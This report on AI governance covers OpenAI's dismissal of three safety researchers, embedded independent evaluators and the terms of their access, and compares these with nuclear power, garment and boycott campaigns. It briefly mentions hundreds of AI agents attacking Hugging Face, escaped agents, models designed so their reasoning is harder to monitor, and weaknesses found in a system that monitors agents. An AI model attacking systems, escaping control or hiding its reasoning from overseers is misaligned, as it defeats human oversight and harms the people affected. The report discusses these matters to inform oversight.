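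At the start of December, incoming committee leaders were resisting a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. More than two dozen members of both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act came closest to addressing the staff's main worry. It would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI, but would not limit how fast they do it. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes.

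## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI signed the White House Accord, agreeing to let independent assessors examine its safety controls. About two days later it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working closely with outsiders. OpenAI, which holds nearly all the evidence, denies this.

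### Readable reasoning and outside access

After late 2024, developers widely adopted models that write out their reasoning, because the technique improved results in mathematics and coding. Readable reasoning was a useful side effect, and OpenAI's researchers relied on it to work out how hundreds of agents had come to attack Hugging Face.

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The worry is that a new design might let a model reason for longer inside its own network and write less of it down. Rivals would be tempted to copy such a design, so one company's promise to avoid it would be hard to keep.

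In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for all the companies to avoid such designs. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

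The researchers also wanted OpenAI to give outsiders more access. When the company agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep its intellectual property private. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work with METR, which hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. So both Korbak and Balesni had work reasons to be in touch with Greenblatt that summer.

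### The leak investigation

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also warned against a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, and Koch points out that the company's own documentation describes the model as harder to monitor.

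Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. On the phones, the investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to any reporter.

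Each of the three describes a different reason.

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR, or with a "third party", through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which message was wrong | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same |
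| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had left her with access she had asked it to remove; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

Disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side, since their contents can no longer clear the researchers or incriminate them. Korbak calls such messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and many people there do use them routinely. But a company looking for a leak will naturally be suspicious of an employee who has erased his conversations with the main suspect.

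### The letter and OpenAI's answer

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they addressed it to OpenAI's board members and to three safety and advisory bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. They said they had worked within their mandates and were not the source for The Information's article. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outside researchers. They also asked it to write down how employees may work with outside groups, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

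OpenAI had first said only that three people had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it said in a public statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but it did not say what the breach was. It also said that it had never dismissed anybody for raising concerns and agreed with the letter on monitoring.

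Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person although all three meetings took place at the same time. This is some evidence of a pretext, but one investigation can find that three people broke the rules in different ways. OpenAI's refusal to put its reasons in writing seems more damaging. If the researchers had passed on secrets, a letter saying which ones would have told them nothing new. The company's lawyers may have feared that such a letter would end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, which is a normal concern whoever is right.

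Both sides agree that there was a leak inquiry, that some of the researchers used Signal, and that OpenAI gave no public details. They disagree about whether these contacts broke the rules at the time and whether safety advocacy played a part in the dismissals. Outsiders cannot check the larger breach because nobody has described it.

The blogger Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, noted that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He considered the request for written rules an important early test. If OpenAI published the rules, outsiders could also check whether it had met that request.

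### The terms for outside assessors

On 12 September, when Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The meaning of that phrase depends on whom the evaluators may talk to, what they may publish, and whether they may tell readers what the company removed.

Anthropic announced its terms first, on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders see much of it and publish their conclusions. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom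 regulators place in large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, which admitted METR by choice, whereas a bank cannot ask its regulator's inspectors to leave.

Only METR has this level of access. Other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish their results.

Anthropic also told its staff not to share certain categories of information with METR, including model architectures, which it said carried a high risk of leaking. This exclusion covers the subject Korbak and Balesni had been working on. METR's staff can test how much of its reasoning a model writes down, but they might not learn, or be free to publish, which design choice made it write less.

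OpenAI had already run a smaller trial. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. The evaluators found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut from the summary, though they expected more openness in future.

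On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's is the most fully described.

| | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreement with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside | Two, under escort | Six | Six, for four months |
| Staff they may talk to | Some technical staff | Staff in general, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
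| What they may publish | A broad summary | Their own assessments, without prior approval | Two reports |
| What the company may remove | Sensitive information | Customer data, legally privileged material, some details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Whether they may discuss removals | No | Yes, including whether they think them justified | Yes, including how removals affect their conclusions |

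Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to discuss removals an essential part of the pilot. The right matters because redactions mislead readers less when they know that something is missing and how important it was. The weakest part of the terms bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell the assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule, because an employee may be mistaken. But an employee with a serious complaint may have no documents, and OpenAI would then decide whether Apollo could report it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could at least say so.

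Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's September pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

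The four arrangements also differ in how independent they are. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked more like contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

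The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors a much narrower scope. OpenAI did not end the work. Whether it narrowed the auditors' scope is harder to judge, because it had never published the terms it had in mind in September.

### Lawmakers, staff and David Robinson

Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, reacted to the first report of the dismissals by asking what OpenAI was hiding. He promised to send the company "a demand for transparency", according to Common Dreams. Companies do not have to answer a letter from one member of Congress. The demand would carry more weight after January, when Casar's party takes control of the House and its committees, which can issue subpoenas.

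Korbak said former colleagues had told the three that they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and OpenAI says that spirited and highly critical debate happens there every day. Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI were not commenting on the case. This fits Korbak's account, but they may instead have been following routine legal advice not to discuss a personnel matter.

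Fear of this kind would weaken the new assessments. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees point out what assessors have missed. Under Apollo's terms, assessors approached by someone OpenAI has not approved must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A nervous employee would therefore have to let OpenAI know that she wanted to talk.

David Robinson's resignation became public on 2 October, the day after the first report of the dismissals, and many articles discussed the two together. The dismissals almost certainly did not cause it, since Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* relays a Business Insider report that he had left the previous week. In September he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI was "changing fast enough".

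Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, gave his reasons on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic headlined "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted developers to adopt the expertise, layers of protection and slower planning of the nuclear and aviation industries. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* adds that he thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

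His essay was mainly about how OpenAI works, and its main example, the Hugging Face attack, was already public. An insider can criticise a company's culture without exposing its secrets, but it is much harder to criticise an unreleased model's design that way, and such criticism is harder to believe without proof.

Bonta's November lawsuit over the escaped agents also accuses OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accusation gives him a reason to request records of how managers treated staff who raised concerns.

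### Protecting secrets or punishing critics

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. Rivals would copy them, and foreign intelligence services want them. A published method for building a more powerful but less readable model could also spread the problem that worried the three researchers. An employer that never acted on leaks would soon have no secrets, and it could not sensibly let each employee decide which outsiders to trust, even with good intentions.

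The same fact can be both a trade secret and a warning. If a company has found a design that hides a model's reasoning, its competitors would pay for the details, and the public has an interest in knowing that the design exists. A company can sometimes give the warning without revealing the secret. For example, it could publish how much of its reasoning a model writes down without explaining how the model works, and Balesni says he made a similar separation when he removed secrets from his proposal. But at present the company alone decides what must stay secret. Koch and his co-authors accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI could answer that it had promised access through agreed channels, and that Signal was not one of them.

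Two earlier cases raise the same suspicion. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, whose account Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, says he had written a memo urging tighter protection of the company's models and methods from espionage, and received a formal warning for sharing it with the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch, and accused her of sexual discrimination.

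These cases are weaker evidence of a pattern than they look. OpenAI employs thousands of people, and reporters are much more interested in dismissed safety researchers than in other dismissed staff, so the public would hear mostly about safety staff even if the company enforced its rules evenly. Better evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other people its security team questioned, and whether it has ever dismissed anyone for using Signal to discuss something unrelated to safety.

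The January case would be easier to resolve than the October one. OpenAI made a specific accusation, and a court could hear from the executive, the male employee and their colleagues without disclosing technical secrets. In October the alleged offence was mishandling secrets, so the evidence may be secret too, though a judge can read such material in private. SB 53 does not protect conversations with METR, so to use that law the researchers would have to rely on what they had told managers inside the company.

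An outside reviewer could settle more than a court could, and sooner. The reviewer could read the investigation's file under a duty of confidence and say publicly only whether the evidence supported the dismissals. The Safety and Security Committee could do this, but it does not have to publish its decisions. The four assessors cannot, because their agreements cover models and the systems that monitor them, not the treatment of staff. Anthropic's terms are broader and let METR publish assessments of the company's practices as well as its models. METR might therefore be able to examine a disputed dismissal there, if Anthropic agreed that a personnel file counted as something an employee could see.

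## Pressure on other industries: nuclear power, garments and consumer brands

When OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, no outside body could force it to produce the evidence. American nuclear engineers who doubted their employers' safety claims in the 1970s were in a stronger position, because members of the public could demand a hearing before a new reactor started up. Nuclear power is the closest precedent for AI because a few companies built the reactors, only specialists could judge them, and officials guarded much of the evidence. Outsiders could understand garment factories and consumer brands more easily, and campaigners in those industries relied on contracts and publicity.

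### The reactor-cooling hearings

In spring 1971 Dan Ford, a young economics graduate working at Harvard, read an official notice that the newspapers had ignored. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was giving the public 30 days to ask for a hearing on the licence for Pilgrim, a new reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. Ford persuaded the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to file a request, which it did hours before the deadline.

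The group's main concern became the emergency cooling system. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency system must flood the core again within about a minute, or the fuel may melt. Designers had relied on simplified computer calculations to show that the system would do this. In late 1970 the AEC tested a small model in Idaho, and steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too unrealistic to prove that full-sized systems would fail, but the test showed that the calculations could be wrong.

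*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic account written soon after the events, reports that the AEC responded in June 1971 with interim rules that every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could already meet. UCS held a press conference about the Idaho tests the next month, and two television networks reported it that evening. In December the board considering another plant, Indian Point 2 in New York, told the AEC that it had serious doubts about the interim rules. To avoid repeating the argument at every plant, the AEC called a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972.

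Henry Kendall was the only physicist among the critics with time to master the subject, and he could seldom attend, so Ford and a lawyer, Myron Cherry, did most of the questioning. The AEC would not let them subpoena documents, but it released many internal memos after they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. One memo showed that two of the AEC's own specialists had rejected the reasoning behind the interim rules before the commissioners adopted them. They received other papers in unmarked envelopes. A scientist from Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his doubts. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, could not name any document he had consulted for his testimony.

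Kendall told the hearing that the laboratory's experts knew more than he did, but "they are not heard". UCS could speak for them because its members did not work for the AEC. The experts risked more. One lost his post as the hearings began, and an Idaho manager who testified that the AEC inhibited open discussion was later moved to other work. Officials denied that this was a reprisal.

The critics were more successful at making their case than at changing the outcome. In autumn 1972, long before it ruled, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the cooling question and proceed with licensing 17 new plants. Moving the dispute to a national hearing had removed it from the only proceedings that could delay a plant. In December 1973 the AEC adopted slightly stricter rules, which Kendall had called largely "cosmetic" when its staff proposed them. The courts did not help the critics much. According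 to Justia's text of the ruling in UCS's own case, the Pilgrim board had rejected 17 of the group's 31 objections outright and set only one for a hearing. In 1975 an appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or run them at lower power, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975).

Trade unions had fared no better a decade earlier, when they challenged a permit for a reactor near Detroit. *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* explains that the Supreme Court let the AEC authorise construction before the agency had reached a final decision on safety. The reactor had a partial meltdown in 1966.

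The institutional changes had a longer-lasting effect than the new rules. In 1973 the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw, who resigned. Congress abolished the AEC the following year and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The hearings had exposed the conflict between promoting reactors and regulating them, though the government also wanted to reorganise energy research after the 1973 oil crisis.

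### Resignations and retaliation

In February 1976 three managers in General Electric's nuclear division, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, resigned together. Time reported that they told the press they would work full time for a ballot measure to curb new reactors in California. Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter, "We cannot prevent major accidents or acts of sabotage." According to Nader's *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, Senator John Pastore, for two decades one of the industry's strongest supporters, invited them to testify, along with an engineer who had just left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

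Like Jacob Coxon at Anthropic fifty years later, the three attracted attention by giving up good jobs. Because they resigned together, they were harder to dismiss than a single discontented employee. They joined a campaign that already had a measure on the ballot. Voters rejected the measure in June by about two to one, but days earlier the state legislature had passed a milder law that blocked new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste. The threat of the ballot measure probably did more than the resignations to produce that law. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California's stated concern was cost rather than reactor safety, which was a federal matter. If Congress overrode state rules on model safety, a court might similarly distinguish between California AI laws that address safety and those that address other concerns.

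In 1978 Congress forbade nuclear employers to punish workers who reported safety problems. Events at Millstone, a Connecticut plant owned by Northeast Utilities, show how little a ban can achieve on its own. George Galatis, an engineer, found that the company was moving all the fuel from one reactor into a cooling pool at each refuelling. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* put the load at 580 fuel assemblies, three times the authorised amount. Galatis wrote a memo in 1992, which managers did not answer for three months. The company later hired consultants to prove him wrong, but they agreed with him. When he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), he learned that its officials had known about the practice for a decade, according to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*.

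Two dozen Millstone employees said the company had fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns, and the NRC fined the company in two of the cases. One of those employees, Paul Blanch, told Time that Galatis knew "the NRC wouldn't protect him". Galatis petitioned the NRC in August 1995 to suspend the reactor's licence, and Time put him on its cover in March 1996.

All three Millstone reactors were out of service by the end of that month. Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends 2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations* reports that the company spent over $1 billion on replacement electricity and changed its top management. The fine, a record at the time, was about a five-hundredth of the cost of the replacement power. The reactor Galatis had complained about never restarted. Connecticut created a council on the plants, which met in public every month, according to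 its first report to the state. In 1999, more than twenty years after Congress banned discrimination against whistleblowers, the NRC reviewed three of Millstone's retaliation cases and set out how to determine whether an employer had discriminated.

Outsiders had the most leverage when they could keep a reactor idle, since each month of delay could cost the owner millions of dollars. The right to intervene in licensing hearings gave them a chance to cause delay and let them question officials under oath. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation mattered less at first because the protection came late and the NRC enforced it weakly, but without insiders the critics would have had much less to ask about. American AI developers need no licence to release a model, so campaigners have no equivalent point at which to demand a hearing.

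### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Workers had seen cracks in the walls the day before, and managers had ordered them back inside.

Unions and labour groups had been asking clothing brands since 2011 to sign a binding safety agreement, but by the end of 2012 only two had done so, too few for it to take effect. Within weeks of the Rana Plaza factory collapse in 2013, dozens had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and the total eventually passed 200. The brands had already refused much the same terms, which is unusually clear evidence that they would not have signed without the disaster. The earlier campaign meant that a text was ready for them to sign.

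The agreement ran for five years and worked as follows.

1. Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on the governing committee, which the International Labour Organization chaired.
2. Independent engineers inspected the factories that supplied the brands and published each report with a timetable for repairs.
3. Brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, and stop buying from any that refused to make them.
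4. Unions could take a brand that broke its promises to arbitration, and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

The Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. By its own count, factories fixed more than 100,000 hazards, including lockable exits, faulty wiring and overloaded floors, though many repairs ran late. In 2016, unions brought two arbitration cases against brands that they said had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. The terms kept the brands' names secret, so shoppers could not tell which brands the unions had accused.

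Several North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, preferred their own scheme, which did not give unions an equal share of control. That scheme also inspected hundreds of factories and got many repaired, so some of the improvement might have come without the unions. But only the Accord gave unions a practical way to force a brand to pay. Bangladeshi factory owners and officials resisted extending the Accord, and in 2020 a local council that included factory owners took over the inspections.

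The inspectors had authority because a factory could close if it lost its main customers, while a brand could usually find another supplier. Like the Accord, Anthropic's agreement with METR lets independent specialists inspect and publish, but no union is a party to it, it has no arbitrator, and METR isn't backed by a big customer prepared to leave Anthropic.

### What boycotts and protests do to companies

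Protesters can also put pressure on a company through its investors. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, opponents of a new plant at Shoreham, on Long Island, shifted the local debate from energy to safety. Rising costs and falling investor confidence eventually led the owner to abandon the plant.

King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, distinguishes damage to a company's sales and finances from damage to its image through the media. He draws on his 2007 study with the sociologist Sarah Soule of 342 protests against listed American companies, reported in the New York Times between 1962 and 1990. King and Soule estimated how each company's share price normally moved with the market, then added up the gaps between its actual and expected returns from 20 days before the protest to five days after. For example, if a share usually moves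 1.2 percent when the market moves 1 percent, but rises only 0.2 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, that day's gap is minus 1 percentage point.

On average the shares fell about 1 percent below expectations. Excluding protests that coincided with other company news, such as layoffs or a lawsuit, the fall was 0.4 percent, which is close to the limit of what the method can distinguish from chance. Returns were about 4 percentage points lower for protests over labour issues than for other protests, and about 5.6 points lower for protests over consumer issues. Longer newspaper articles were also associated with bigger falls. Neither the size of the crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a reliable difference.

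Boycotts that attract national attention often win concessions. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede if the boycott got heavy coverage, especially if their reputations had recently declined. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies conceded (37 percent), and an earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. The rate for all boycotts must be lower, because most never reach a national newspaper. A summary from the Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches, covers 133 boycotts of 177 companies. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5 percent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage.

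Danye Wang, an accounting professor, tracked customers' behavior through store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that consumer pressure rarely changed shopping habits, and that investors, suppliers and regulators may have more power. This is consistent with King's results, since a company can worry about its reputation even when sales hold up.

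It also helps to explain why OpenAI reacted so quickly to the ChatGPT boycott when so few users took part. The coverage probably worried the company more than the lost subscriptions. OpenAI had no listed shares at the time, so investors' alarm could not show in a daily share price. Anthropic has had a share price since November 2026, so protesters there can now address public investors too. However, a fall of half a percent is smaller than the ordinary daily movement in many large companies' shares.

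Concessions may also be partly for show. In 2001 Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition had called racist and promised to spend 35 percent more with minority businesses, a promise outsiders could in principle check. Burger King, by contrast, answered a 1990 boycott over its sponsorship of television programmes with newspaper advertisements supporting "traditional American values on television". McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, found that boycotted companies tend to publicise more of their good works afterwards, which can repair a reputation without changing the practice at issue. King also wonders whether frequent boycotts are losing their effect, and told Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research that companies might now do better to "wait it out".

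### Research on AI workers before 2025

Academics began studying activism by AI workers well before the union drive at DeepMind. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield surveyed the previous six years of activism and attributed its successes to a shared culture and the shortage of skilled researchers, but warned that these advantages might not last. William Boag and colleagues catalogued 150 collective actions by technology workers in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (2022), and argued that such action deserved as much attention as technical fixes for unfair systems.

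*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, examines why employees think they should have a say. Some are subject to the systems themselves. Others argue that they should control what their labour produces, or that they know the systems better than anyone else. The last argument is the strongest in a closed company, though it is least useful to contract workers who see only a small part of the product.

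Two disputes at Google suggest what staff pressure could and could not achieve. In 2019 the company scrapped an outside ethics council about a week after announcing it, following a petition by more than 2,000 employees against one of its members. In late 2020 more than 2,000 employees protested when the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Google said she had resigned and did not take her back. Cancelling a council that had not yet met caused Google some embarrassment, but reinstating Gebru would have meant giving up control over its staff and their publications.

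### Few, technical and closed

The table applies the three features of the AI industry to each of the five channels of pressure.

| Channel | Few firms | Technical work | Closed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Helps: one letter can reach most of the leading firms. Hinders: people who leave have few other places to go | Helps: specialists are hard to replace. Hinders: other staff have much less influence | Helps: outsiders need what staff know. Hinders: sharing it can cost them their jobs |
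| Customers | Helps: everyone knows whom to boycott. Hinders: the alternative may do the same thing | Helps: large buyers can hire experts to set conditions. Hinders: ordinary users cannot judge safety | Helps: a large buyer can insist on disclosure. Hinders: others cannot tell if a promise was kept |
| Courts and officials | Helps: one case can affect much of the industry. Hinders: each defendant can afford a long fight | Helps: experts can expose a weak defence. Hinders: it is hard to prove what caused a harm | Helps: a lawsuit can open the files. Hinders: a settlement can close them again |
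| Legislation | Helps: a law can cover the leaders without burdening small firms. Hinders: governments depend on the same firms | Helps: legislators listen to eminent scientists. Hinders: definitions leave gaps and date quickly | Helps: disclosure is a modest first demand. Hinders: legislators must guess at the risks |
| Reputation | Helps: a scandal attaches to a famous name. Hinders: one more bad story may add little | Helps: an insider's warning carries weight. Hinders: many dangers are hard to explain | Helps: leaks are news. Hinders: the company chooses most of what the public sees |

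Yakov Bart, a marketing professor, said that boycotts are less likely to succeed against companies with a lot of market power (Mello-Klein, 2023, *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?*). Clothing brands could drop an unsafe factory because there were thousands of others, whereas an AI developer's customers have only a few rivals to turn to. King and Soule found that companies with heavy press coverage in the previous year lost less when protesters targeted them, perhaps because investors had already made up their minds. The same may be true of the leading AI developers, which are in the news every day.

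A joint agreement should be easier to reach in AI than in the garment industry, since the Accord needed more than 200 signatures and an AI agreement might need six. But antitrust law is a bigger worry for AI developers, because a pause would limit what they produce. The brands agreed only to share the work of making factories safe, and each could still sell as much clothing as it liked.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) could challenge the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) without matching its knowledge, by finding a weak point in the official case and getting the AEC's own experts to confirm it. METR and Redwood Research do comparable work on AI, but their task is harder. The reactor experts at Oak Ridge worked in government laboratories, outside the companies that sold the reactors, whereas most people with equivalent knowledge of the leading AI models work for the developers, and many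 own shares in them. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute are the nearest equivalent to Oak Ridge, but developers decide how much access they get.

Technical difficulty is less of an obstacle to outside pressure when people can see the danger, as they could see the cracks in the Rana Plaza building. But nobody outside an AI developer can see that a model has begun to hide its reasoning.

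The AEC was secretive, but its civilian reactor programme was not classified and the agency was subject to the Freedom of Information Act. AI developers are private companies, so the Act covers only their dealings with the government. The Intercept used it to obtain documents about OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon. For anything else, outsiders depend on lawsuits, leaks and what the companies agree to disclose.

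The Accord made promises easy to verify because its inspectors published what they found in each factory, and anybody could follow the repairs. Embedded evaluators could do something similar for AI, but Millstone shows that access may not be enough. The NRC could inspect the plant and close it, but its officials tolerated the overloaded pool until an engineer and a magazine embarrassed them. METR, by contrast, cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model.
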